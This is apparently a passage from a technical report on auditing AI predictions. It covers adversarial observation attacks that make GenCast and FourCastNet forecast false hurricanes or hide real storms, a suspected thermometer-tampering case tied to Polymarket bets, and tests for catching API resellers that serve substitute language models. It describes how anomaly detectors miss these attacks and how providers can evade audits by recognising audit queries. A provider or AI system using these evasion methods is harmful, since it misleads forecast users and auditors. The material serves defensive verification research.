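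PRML's own code also needs an outside check. Its documentation describes four independent implementations that produce identical hashes, but Öztürk wrote all four, so they could share a mistake. In September 2026, in *Independent cryptographic review of PRML*, he sought $6,000 for a first outside review by someone who would try to break the system as well as read the code. One question for the reviewer is whether one sealed commitment can open as two different sets of criteria.

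## AI weather forecasts: an intact model fed altered observations

Someone who alters the observations fed into an AI weather model can get a false forecast out of it without changing the model. Those observations come from satellites, aircraft, ships, balloons and ground stations, many of which belong to other organisations or other countries. Checking the model files against their approved hashes can show that nobody has changed the model, and a sealed record can show that nobody has changed the forecast afterwards, but neither covers the input data.

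### From scattered readings to a starting grid

A global weather model needs a value for every point on a grid, but instruments are rarely at the grid points. Forecasting centres fill the grid by data assimilation, which combines new observations with a short-range forecast based on earlier ones. Suppose the forecast temperature at a grid point is 10°C, with a typical error of 1 degree, and a nearby thermometer reads 12°C, with a typical error of 2 degrees. Weighting each value by the inverse square of its typical error gives the forecast four times the weight of the thermometer, so the estimate is 10.4°C. If someone heats the thermometer to 17°C, the estimate rises only to 11.4°C, and the centre may well discard the reading as too far from the forecast.

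A traditional model then uses the equations of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change, whereas an AI model has learned from past weather how one grid tends to follow another. GenCast, an AI model from Google, takes the two latest grids and predicts the next one, 12 hours ahead. It starts from random noise and refines it into the predicted grid, so each run gives a slightly different forecast. That grid then becomes an input for the next step, and four steps make a two-day forecast.

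Small changes can grow because each forecast step starts from the previous step's output, including its errors. If each step enlarges an error by 50%, the error is about five times its original size after four steps. Random errors partly cancel out, but deliberate changes can be chosen to add up. Suppose n inputs have equal influence on the predicted wind over London, and each changes by the same tiny amount. The typical combined effect is proportional to √n if the directions are random, but to n if someone chooses every direction to strengthen the wind. With a million inputs, the chosen changes have 1,000 times the effect of random ones. The actual advantage is smaller because real inputs differ in influence, but chosen changes can still move a forecast when each is too small to notice in any one reading.

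### False hurricanes and hidden storms

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) tested altered observations on GenCast. They randomly picked 100 of the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, and a random time in 2022 for each. They then used the model's parameters to find small changes to the starting grids that would make GenCast forecast extreme wind, heat or rain there two days later.

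They capped the added noise at 0.25% of the usual error in the short-range forecast, an amount they consider smaller than a single satellite could contribute. On average, the false forecasts of wind and temperature became extreme at about 0.08%, and those of rain at less than 0.05%. At the cap, the attack could add 24.6°C to the predicted temperature, 221 millimetres to the predicted 12-hour rainfall, or 30.7 metres per second to the predicted 12-hour average wind, which is about the peak wind of a Category 1 hurricane.

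The paper loosely describes this as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements. The changes in the experiments covered the whole grid, and the percentages measure the amount of noise added, not the share of readings changed. One satellite could plausibly affect the whole grid, since a satellite in polar orbit scans the entire Earth about every 12 hours.

The researchers also hid real events from the forecasts, altering the data two and a half days before each one peaked. For Cyclone Amphan in 2020, the predicted rain disappeared from the target area, and the intermediate maps showed the storm plausibly weakening over the ocean. For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the predicted track no longer reached New Orleans. The attack on the 2006 European heat wave went too far and produced forecast temperatures of 5 to 10°C around the North Sea, which a human forecaster would surely have questioned.

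### A detector with an unrealistic advantage

Weather centres already screen for faulty instruments by checking whether each observation fits its neighbours, earlier readings and the best current estimate. Imgrund and colleagues gave the defender a stronger tool, a chi-square test of whether the data vary more than they should. They also assumed that the normal amount of error never changes and that the defender knows it exactly, neither of which is true at a real centre. The test still caught only about 3% of the wind and temperature attacks and 0.2% of the rain attacks, although it usually caught more than 95% of attacks made with two older methods.

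The test has little power because chance variation in the measured variance is almost as large as the change the attack causes. The variance measured from n independent values typically differs from the true variance by a fraction √(2/n), which is 0.063% for one of GenCast's grids of about 5 million values. An attack that raises the variance by 0.08% is therefore only 1.3 times the typical chance variation. If the defender accepts one false alarm per 1,000 clean grids, the test catches about 3% of such attacks. Accepting one in 20 raises this to about 35%, but a centre that checks four grids a day would then get a false alarm every five days on average. A drift of 0.1% in the normal error would hide the attack altogether.

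### Two attacks on FourCastNet

Two other studies support the finding that someone can steer AI weather models, but they are weaker evidence that the tampering would go unnoticed. In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) set the more precise goal of moving the forecast for one place to a chosen value while leaving forecasts elsewhere unchanged and preserving the natural patterns in the input. Their method puts most of the change into small local fluctuations and little into the broad weather pattern.

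FABLE was tested on two models, one of them an adapted version of NVIDIA's AI weather model FourCastNet. The temperature targets were 9 to 10 degrees above or below the original forecast. On all four datasets, FABLE's altered inputs stayed closer to the originals than those of five rival methods, but it often hit the target less accurately. In the FourCastNet temperature tests, its error at the target was nearly five times that of the best rival, which also changed the forecast less in other places.

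Deng and colleagues then ran three standard anomaly detectors on FABLE's altered FourCastNet inputs. The detectors caught 7%, 53% and 95% of them, but only 65% of the last detector's flags were correct. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and altered inputs, that detector also flagged about half of the clean ones. Almost every input at a weather centre is clean, so most of its flags there would be false alarms and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

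*Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) reports a similar weakness in FourCastNet. The model's developers had shown that it tolerates random noise in its starting data. Arif and colleagues distorted its forecasts with deliberately chosen changes to that data whose overall size (the square root of the sum of their squares) was smaller than that of the noise. A change to surface temperature alone was 56.5% of the size of the noise, and a temperature change confined to a block over South America was 10.5%.

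These totals make the attacks look subtler than they were, because the random noise covers all 20 of the model's variables, while the first attack concentrates its change in temperature. Each temperature value therefore moved, on average, about 2.5 times (0.565 × √20) as far as it would have under the random noise. For the South American block, the same calculation gives a factor of about two. The regional attack changed the region's forecast but did not reproduce the target temperatures, possibly because the model mixes in information from surrounding areas.

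### How far this is from a working weather centre

Nobody ran these attacks on an operational forecasting system, and all three studies gave the attacker the model's parameters. That is realistic for now, because developers have published the parameters of many leading weather models, including GenCast and FourCastNet. If a centre kept its parameters secret, the attacker would have to work by trial and error. Imgrund and colleagues note that 1,000 trials on a model that runs every 12 hours would take about 500 days.

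Secrecy may protect simpler forecasting models less. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) misled, without having access to it, a model that predicts single series, such as a customer's electricity use. But they aimed to make its predictions worse in general, which is much easier than making a weather model forecast a hurricane at a chosen point on a global grid.

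The attack on GenCast also skipped assimilation, the step in which the centre combines observations from all sources into a grid. Imgrund and colleagues altered the finished grid, but an attacker who controls a satellite can alter only that satellite's observations before assimilation. The attacker would have to work out the changes without seeing the final grid, and assimilation might weaken their effect. Some newer AI systems forecast directly from observations, which could make the changes easier to calculate.

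Centres also keep issuing new forecasts, so the attacker has to keep altering observations. If a detector has an independent 3% chance of catching each altered run, it has an 11% chance of catching at least one of four. Repeated tampering might also help the attacker, because each assimilated grid carries traces of earlier false data into the next.

Imgrund and colleagues recommended delaying the large-scale use of AI weather models unless centres can fully trust their data sources, but forecasters already use them. The US National Hurricane Center has done so since June 2025. An attacker would have to deceive the center's human forecasters as well as the model, a safeguard that the experiments left out.

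### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

A suspected case of real tampering was much cruder. On 15 April 2026, the temperature recorded at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon, fell to 16.9°C, then jumped to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). The same station had recorded an unexpected 4-degree rise on the evening of 6 April.

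These readings settled bets on Polymarket, a website where people bet on real-world events. One trader staked $119 on 15 April and made a $21,398 profit, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). That payout implies a market probability of about 1 in 180. The stake was 20 times the trader's usual amount, and the trader later deleted the account.

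France's weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police. The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services*, a notice from the French gambling regulator, ANJ. Forum users suggested that someone had used a hair dryer or a lighter, but ANJ wrote only that sensors "may have been hacked". In July, ANJ had internet providers block Polymarket, partly because people could manipulate some of the wagers (Kar-Gupta, 2026, *France blocks access to Polymarket website*).

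The press reports mention no effect on any forecast. But a false reading can also corrupt the record used to judge forecasts. Anyone who had sealed a prediction of 22°C for the airport that morning would have looked very skilful, and an auditor checking the hash and timestamp would have found nothing wrong.

Polymarket switched to a sensor at another Paris airport, Le Bourget, but still relied on a single station. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Polymarket's competitor Kalshi made an agreement with The Weather Company in August to strengthen the data it uses to settle weather bets.

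### Checking the observations

Comparing neighbouring stations is a good way to detect tampering like this. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike. The airport's own humidity readings fell sharply at about the same time. Heating air from 16.9 to 21.9°C without changing its moisture lowers the relative humidity by about a quarter, so a hot object near the sensor would explain both readings. A gust of warm, dry air could also explain them, but it would probably have reached other stations too.

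The meteorologist Ruben Hallali, one of the people who reported the anomaly, was watching the station because his company certifies insurance policies that pay out automatically when the weather meets set conditions. An auditor could look for independent observers like him, who have their own reasons to keep copies of the data. Comparing neighbouring stations would be much less effective against the attack on GenCast, because its changes were within the normal error.

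If each instrument digitally signs its readings, an auditor can detect a change made between the sensor and the weather centre. But the signatures would not reveal that a 21.9°C reading came from a heated thermometer, or that a satellite operator who holds the signing key had altered the data before signing it.

The auditor also needs an archive of the original observations, the assimilated grids and the random numbers that GenCast used. Replaying the forecast from the archived grid can confirm that the approved model produced it, but if the grid was false, the replay will reproduce the false forecast. With the original observations, the auditor can rebuild the grid without one data source. If a predicted hurricane disappears only when the auditor removes a particular satellite, the auditor has reason to examine that satellite's data more closely. The data may still be genuine, because that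 satellite may have been the only one with a good view of the storm. An AI forecast takes less than ten minutes on one computer, so leaving out each of a hundred satellites in turn would take under 17 hours of forecasting, plus the heavier computation needed to rebuild the grid each time.

An auditor can also compare the AI forecast with one from a physics-based model, since changes tuned to one AI model's parameters may not affect a different model in the same way. Imgrund and colleagues warn against running the physics-based model only when the AI model predicts an extreme event, because an attack that hides a hurricane from the AI forecast would never trigger the check. Running both models every time avoids this problem but loses much of the computing time that the AI model saves. A disagreement is also weak evidence of tampering, because AI models sometimes predict extreme weather earlier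 and more accurately than physics-based ones. Before treating a disagreement as suspicious, the auditor would have to measure how often the two models disagree on data that nobody has reason to suspect.

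## Services that sell one model under another's name

Most customers of a large language model, an AI that writes text, use it by sending requests to an endpoint, an internet address where a provider offers a named model. The provider can answer with a cheaper model and still bill for the named one. Customers can't detect the substitution by hashing the model file because they don't have a copy.

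A provider might substitute a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family, a retrained version, or a quantised copy, which stores each parameter less precisely and so costs less to run (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*). Quantised copies are hard to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the text of four models from that of their quantised copies, and the classifiers did no better than chance, with about 50% accuracy. Asking the model its name is also unreliable, because the provider can add a hidden instruction to give a different one.

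### Seventeen resellers and 187 papers

Companies such as OpenAI and Google do not sell access to their models in every country, and their prices put off some researchers, so some turn to unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the German information security centre CISPA, found 17 such services in the code published with 187 scientific papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers. Individuals who did not properly identify themselves ran 15 of the services.

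From September to December 2025, the team tested eight models on each of three popular services, 24 endpoints in all. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed a fingerprint check, which compares an endpoint's replies with those of known models. Three more matched the right model, but much less closely than the official endpoint did. The team also gave the models a medical exam, on which Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% when bought from Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers. These results are weak evidence about the other 14 services, since the team chose the three partly for their popularity.

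### What a fingerprint match is worth

To build a set of fingerprints, the auditor sends the same queries to many known models and records how each one tends to reply. The auditor then sends those queries to the suspect endpoint and looks for the closest match. One simple query asks for eight random digits. Language models favour some digit sequences over others, and which ones they favour differs between models. *SLICE* (2026) compares two models and finds that each one's most common reply is one the other almost never gives.

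Such queries can also show what share of requests a provider diverts to another model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) aims to estimate this share. Suppose a group of replies makes up 2% of the named model's output and 40% of the substitute's. If it makes up 5.8% of the endpoint's output, the provider is diverting about (5.8 − 2) / (40 − 2), or 10%, of the requests.

Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap, a program that turns an endpoint's replies into a list of numbers and matches the endpoint to the known model whose stored list is closest. OpenAI's own GPT-5 endpoint was closest to GPT-5, at a distance of 13.1. One reseller's "GPT-5" endpoint was closest to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, at a distance of 20.9.

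That reseller was probably not running GLM-4-9B. It was the nearest match in the database, but a distance of 20.9 is large. On a mathematics contest, the "GPT-5" endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official endpoint, while Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size to GLM-4-9B, scored 3.33%. The reseller may have used a model that was missing from the database, or GPT-5 with unusual settings.

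Some of the other mismatches are hard to explain as cheating. One reseller's "GPT-5-mini" looked like GPT-5, which is larger and more expensive. Either the reseller was careless about where it sent requests, or the test confused two closely related models.

At least some resellers were very likely not delivering the official model unchanged, because eleven failures is well above the number expected from false alarms. On endpoints that Zhang and colleagues set up themselves, so that they knew which model was answering, LLMmap flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At that false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one failure on average. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI coding services, measured a false-alarm rate of 14.6% for LLMmap, which would produce three or four. It is much less certain which resellers were not delivering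 the official model, or what they were running. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a match as support for substitution, not proof, and make no claim about the resellers' intentions.

Gemini-2.5-flash, which did so badly on the medical exam, passed the fingerprint check at all three resellers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers ran the real model but switched off or cut back its step-by-step reasoning to save money. The model would then keep its style of reply, and so pass the check, but answer hard questions much less well. Customers would get the named model without the performance they paid for.

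### Comparing two sets of replies

An auditor can check whether the endpoint differs from the named model by comparing its replies with those of a trusted copy, without a database of suspect models. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample problem, in which a statistician tests whether two sets of observations could have come from the same source.

The auditor sends the same prompts to the trusted copy and to the endpoint, several times each, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. The auditor then compares replies in pairs, counting the positions at which both have the same token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose that two trusted replies agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, two endpoint replies also agree at 12, and one of each agree at 9. The test adds the first two averages and subtracts twice the third:

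12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6

If the same model wrote both sets, pairs with one reply from each set would agree about as often as pairs from the same set, and the result would be close to zero. To test whether chance could produce a result of 6, the auditor pools all the replies, splits them at random into two groups and repeats the calculation, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of these splits give 6 or more, the auditor flags the endpoint.

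The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and otherwise altered copies when it used ten replies to each of 25 prompts. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and flagged 11, for less than $1 per audit. They accepted two standard levels of numerical precision as honest and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both.

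This test flags an endpoint when its replies differ from the reference model's, which can happen for many reasons. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and the replies that Gao and colleagues printed varied less than the reference model's. A different model could explain this, but so could a changed setting. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) points out that a similar test cannot distinguish a different model from the right model with an added search tool.

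### Ranking one reply among a hundred

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the endpoint. The auditor runs the same prompt 100 times on a trusted copy of the model and scores every reply, including the endpoint's, by how unusual its words are. At each position in a reply, the trusted copy lists the possible next tokens from most to least probable, and the auditor notes the actual token's place in the list. The score is the average of the logarithms of these places. The endpoint's reply then gets a rank r among the 100 trusted replies, from 0 for the least unusual to 1 for the most.

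If the endpoint runs the same model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A substitute's replies tend to bunch together, often at the unusual end. To measure bunching over n prompts, the auditor sorts the ranks and compares each with the value it would have if they were evenly spaced:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

With four prompts, the evenly spaced values are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90 give a total of 0.02, which is unremarkable. Ranks of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61, which is suspicious because an endpoint serving the advertised model would exceed 0.46 at most about 5% of the time. A real audit uses about 100 prompts.

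The rank test is also less sensitive to trivial differences than the two-sample test. One provider's endpoint dropped the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character by one place. A version of the two-sample test that compares characters flagged the endpoint every time, while the rank test did so in 19% of trials. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit quantised copies of two of the three models in the study. Both tests need a trusted copy of the model, and the rank test needs the model's parameters to score the replies, so it can't be used on models whose developers keep the parameters secret.

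### Partial diversion and honest variation

A provider that diverts only some of its requests to another model is much harder to catch with the two-sample test. The test's result is a squared distance, so it shrinks with the square of the diverted share. If complete substitution gives a result of 6, diverting 10% of requests gives 6 × 0.1², or 0.06. Cai and colleagues found that when an endpoint sent 20% of its requests to an 8-bit copy, the test flagged it about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest endpoint.

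A more sensitive test can flag honest providers by mistake, because they do not all run a model in the same way. They choose its temperature, which controls how often it picks less likely words. They may also penalise repeated words or add standing instructions. These settings can change the replies more than substituting another model does.

*KBF* (2026) looks for wrong answers that a model repeatedly gives near the limits of its knowledge. In its own evaluation, it detected all 155 substitutions and flagged none of 16 honest endpoints, but a sample of 16 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 17%. When Lu and colleagues tried the method on an honest service running Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning on, it flagged the service in 67.5% of audits. Three other tests flagged the same model every time the provider switched reasoning off.

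More queries make such false accusations more likely, because the difference is real and extra data makes it easier to detect. In one set of trials by Lu and colleagues, honest services failed 23.7% of the time, and 37.0% of the time with four times as much testing. The remedy extends what Gao and colleagues did with their two levels of precision. The auditor lists every authorised setting and flags the service only if its replies fit none of them. For Qwen3.5-27B, this cut the false-alarm rate from 68.6% to 1.4%.

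### API-TAIL

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues), a test published in October 2026 by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with partial diversion and honest variation together. It is based on the idea that a setting shifts all of an endpoint's replies a little, whereas diversion adds a few replies that look odd by themselves.

The auditor sends each prompt once and scores the reply with a trusted copy of the named model. If the copy gives a token the probability p, the surprise of that token is −log p. The copy's probabilities also imply how much surprise to expect at each position and how much it should vary. The score z adds up the surprise beyond what was expected and divides by its typical variation:

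z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise of token t, Hₜ is the expected surprise at that position and σₜ² is its variance.

Suppose that at each of 30 positions the model produces either a likely word, with a probability of 80%, or an unlikely one, with a probability of 20%. A reply from this model contains six unlikely words on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. In this example, z is the number of unlikely words minus 6, divided by 2.2. A reply with 13 unlikely words has a z of 3.2, and only about 0.3% of replies from the model would have a z at least that high.

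If the provider has set the temperature to 0.5 instead of 1, the probabilities become 94% and 6%, and an honest reply contains fewer than two unlikely words on average. If the auditor still assumes a temperature of 1, honest replies have an average z of about −1.9, and a substitute's reply with nine unlikely words scores 1.4, which looks harmless. At the correct temperature, the same reply scores 5.6.

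The auditor does not know the temperature, so the program tries 151 values from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the z scores closest to zero. Using a single temperature for the whole batch corrects for a shift that affects every reply, but leaves unusual replies detectable. The auditor then counts the replies whose z score is still above 3.

To set the threshold for this count, the auditor runs the trusted copy in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations that differ in temperature, penalties, instructions and precision. For each configuration, the auditor simulates 2,000 honest audits and finds the count that only 5% of them exceed. The threshold is the highest of these counts. For 200 replies, the threshold was between 5 and 8, depending on the model and the length of the replies.

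Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 apparently honest endpoints for two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, with replies limited to 30 tokens and to 400 tokens. The highest false-alarm rate for any endpoint was 6.9%. They judged honesty from the providers' documentation and a short check that the endpoint obeyed its temperature setting, so some of the 26 may have diverted a small share of requests without being detected.

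The result depends on a good list of configurations. When the team left out repetition penalties, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of short-reply audits. Another provider openly adds its own instructions to customers' requests, and the full test flagged its endpoint in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that providers state the permitted settings in advance as part of what they claim to sell, so that they cannot invent an innocent configuration after failing an audit.

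To measure the test's power, the team mixed replies from real substitute models into replies from the named model. They did not catch an actual provider cheating. The table shows how often the test detected substitution when 10% of the replies came from a substitute.

| Named model and replies | Substitute | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Previous release, from another provider | 33% | 62% |
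| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Previous release, from another provider | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Previous release, from its developer | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, short | Smaller Gemma model | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, long | Smaller Gemma model | 100% | 100% |

With 200 requests, API-TAIL had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitute in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute, named model and reply length. The team also adapted the two-sample and rank tests, setting their thresholds over the same configurations, but these versions had no power to detect the main substitutes on short replies. An API-TAIL audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

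In the third row, the test detected the diversion at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the replies came from the previous release on its developer's platform. The same release from another provider was much easier to detect, so how a provider runs the substitute can matter as much as which model it is. This swap would save little money because the two releases are the same size, but a provider might make it for convenience.

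The test can also miss very small diversions. If a provider diverts 3% of its requests, about six replies in 200 come from the substitute, which is too few to exceed the threshold of seven unless some honest replies are also unusual. The experiments did not cover diversions above 25%. If a provider replaced every reply, the alignment would fit the temperature to the substitute, which might hide part of the difference between the two models.

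### When the provider recognises the auditor

A provider can defeat all these tests in the way Godinot describes, by recognising the auditor's queries and sending only those to the real model. A request for eight random digits is easy to recognise, and so is the same prompt sent ten times in a row.

Zhu and colleagues therefore draw their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and send each one only once. API-TAIL also uses WildChat, along with coding and mathematics questions. If audit queries look like other users' queries, the provider can pass only by answering ordinary requests honestly. But WildChat is public, so a provider could store its prompts and check incoming queries against them. Zhu and colleagues also did not test their method against a provider that knows exactly how the method works and sends the substitute model only the prompts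 for which its replies would look normal.

API-TAIL could avoid much of this because it needs only a prompt and its reply. Customers could give an auditor their requests from last month and the replies they received. The provider could not have recognised these as audit queries, since nobody had yet decided to use them for an audit. The auditor would have to sample at random, protect the customers' privacy and make sure that the customers had not edited the replies. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes a scheme for fairness audits that hides the queries with cryptography, but the provider has to take part. Hardware attestation and provider-assisted replay of requests also require the provider to take part.

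### From text to numbers

Many forecasting models are easier to check than a language model. The consultancy's electricity model gives the same forecast every time it gets the same inputs, so an auditor with a trusted copy can check a forecast by rerunning it, without statistics about word choice. An auditor without a copy can record the model's forecasts for a large set of invented weather scenarios on the day of approval and rerun some of those scenarios later. It is best to repeat each scenario only once, since the provider might learn to recognise them.

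The statistical tests apply better to models with random outputs, such as GenCast. An auditor could run a trusted copy 100 times on the same starting grids and rank the published wind speed for London among the results, as Zhu and colleagues rank a reply. The two-sample test also works if the auditor replaces the count of matching tokens with a measure of how close two numbers are. Setting the threshold over all legitimate configurations is just as useful here, because honest forecast providers also differ in hardware and rounding.

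Fingerprints based on random digits or wrong answers do not work on weather models, which accept only weather data and have no conversational habits. The surprise score requires a model that gives probabilities for its possible outputs, and many forecasting models return only one number. Each number also provides less evidence than a reply of several hundred words. If the auditor sees only one published forecast a day, collecting 200 takes more than six months.

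Copying temperature alignment for electricity forecasts would be risky. The equivalent would be to estimate one overall correction for the whole batch and then look for outliers. If someone had secretly lowered every forecast by 2%, the correction would cancel out the change and the tampered forecasts would pass the check.

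## Proving which model produced a prediction

An auditor can test a reseller's replies without the reseller's help, but the evidence is only statistical, and the reseller can cheat if it recognises the auditor. A provider that wants outsiders to trust it can offer better evidence. It can let an auditor rerun its predictions, attach a mathematical proof to each one, commit to every step of the computation and reveal a few steps on request, or have its hardware sign a statement of what it is running.

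Publishing a model does not prove that it produced a given prediction. In July 2026, Elon Musk, the owner of the social network X, promised to publish all of X's code and invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matched it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). In August, X released the code that ranks posts in its "For You" feed, including the filter for problematic content, as Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub*. The AI company SpaceXAI had invited Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, to help with the release. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, wrote that simply releasing the running weights could lead to fraud and "would not even pin which system was released". Only X can see which file its servers load, so outsiders cannot confirm a match by hashing the published file.

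The provider has to prove that the model with fingerprint C computes output y from input x, where C is the fingerprint of the approved parameters.

### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

When an auditor replays a prediction on a trusted copy of the model, the result may differ even if the provider is honest, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 after each addition. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

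A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models, splits long sums among many small units. The order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip handles together. In the electricity model, a different order might change the forecast by a tiny fraction of a megawatt. In a language model, it can change which of two almost equally likely words is chosen, and that word then affects the rest of the reply. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and gave 80 different replies.

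With DiFR (divergence from reference), the auditor feeds the provider's reply into a trusted copy of the model instead of generating a new reply. The auditor then checks each token given the ones before it, so one different word doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison.

The auditor also has to account for randomness in how tokens are chosen. A common sampling program gives every possible token a score, adds a random amount to each and picks the highest total. The random amounts come from a seed, a starting number that produces the same sequence every time. If the provider and the auditor share the seed, the auditor knows which token to expect.

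Suppose the totals are 3.2 for "falls" and 3.1 for "rises", so the auditor expects "falls". If the provider's reply has "rises", the gap is 0.1, which rounding might explain. If the reply instead has a word with a total of −1.5, the gap is 4.7, which rounding could hardly explain. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from honest setups on various chips.

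Over 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on copies of the model compressed from 16 bits per parameter to 4. Within 300 tokens, it distinguished these copies from the original almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.999 over false-alarm rates of up to 1%. A subtler change, compressing the model's working memory of the conversation to 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

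Sharing the seed also exposes a provider that adjusts the temperature of a compressed model until its replies are, on average, as surprising as the original's. This adjustment reduced a detector based on average surprise to little better than chance, but DiFR still caught the compressed model.

However, the provider has to let customers choose the seed. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so no seed is needed, and customers can already check open models this way. But a dishonest provider could run the right model for requests at that temperature and a different model for all others.

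### Comparing the model's internal numbers

Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version of DiFR that compares activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to its output. Each token has thousands of activations, so the provider reduces them to a short list of numbers by multiplying them by a random matrix that the auditor can reproduce. The auditor does the same with the trusted copy's activations and measures the distance between the two lists. This version detected 4-bit compression within two tokens, because the activations differ even when both models choose the same word.

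This version of the check gives weaker evidence of where the text came from. An employee could type a false forecast by hand, run the approved model over it and send the genuine activations. The check does remove the financial reason for substituting another model, since the provider has to run the approved one anyway. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both versions when the stakes are high.

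### Replay that matches to the last bit

Any tolerance for rounding lets a cheat alter predictions within that tolerance. If an auditor accepts electricity forecasts within 10 megawatts of the replay, the consultancy can shift every forecast by 9 megawatts. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that the tolerance is often unnecessary. Standard software on NVIDIA's GPUs gave bit-for-bit identical results when the type of chip, the software, the exact parameters, the batch size and the way the model was split across chips all stayed the same. The exceptions were some programs for compressed models, in which parallel units add their results in whatever order they finish.

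A provider can therefore make exact replay possible by recording these conditions. Most of them rarely change, and the batch size takes only one whole number per step to record. The content of other requests in the batch did not affect the results, so the auditor need not read other customers' messages. The auditor can often detect a false record, because a different chip or batch size usually changes the rounding, although some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results.

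The auditor doesn't need the same chips either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several types of NVIDIA GPU. In a test on one block of a small language model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. The program is slow, but the auditor can check just a sample of replies. Cankaya's figures imply that about 30 server processors could check 3,200 replies a day from a large model, which would give a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreports one reply in 1,000.

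Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical tests to remain necessary because providers use many kinds of chips and software. The disagreement is mostly over what providers will agree to record. A regulator could require a bank to log its batch sizes, but an anonymous reseller probably won't log them. Cankaya's program also covers only NVIDIA chips and does not yet handle models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as most leading models do.

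A provider can also change the computation so that the order of addition no longer matters. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, and *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes software that uses them to get identical results on an ordinary processor and a GPU. In a test on a model that outlines objects in images, the whole-number version matched the original on all 65,536 pixels. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results on three generations of GPU for linear layers, which account for much of a language model's arithmetic. This approach probably suits small forecasting models best, since they need little computing power.

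Every form of replay requires the auditor to have the parameters, which a firm like Two Sigma would be reluctant to hand over.

### A proof that hides the parameters

A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider keep its parameters secret. On the day of approval, the provider publishes a commitment to them. Unlike an ordinary hash of the whole file, this commitment lets the provider later prove statements about the parameters without revealing them.

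The provider then rounds the model's parameters and rewrites the model as additions and multiplications of whole numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime. It replaces functions that are hard to express this way, such as exponentials, with tables of inputs and outputs, and the proof shows that every input-output pair the model used is in the table.

Most of the remaining work consists of long sums, and a technique called sumcheck lets a verifier check a sum without adding up the terms. Suppose g(a, b) = 1 + 2a + 3ab, and the provider claims that the four values of g with a and b set to 0 or 1 add up to 11. It sends a formula for the total over b:

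g(a, 0) + g(a, 1) = 2 + 7a

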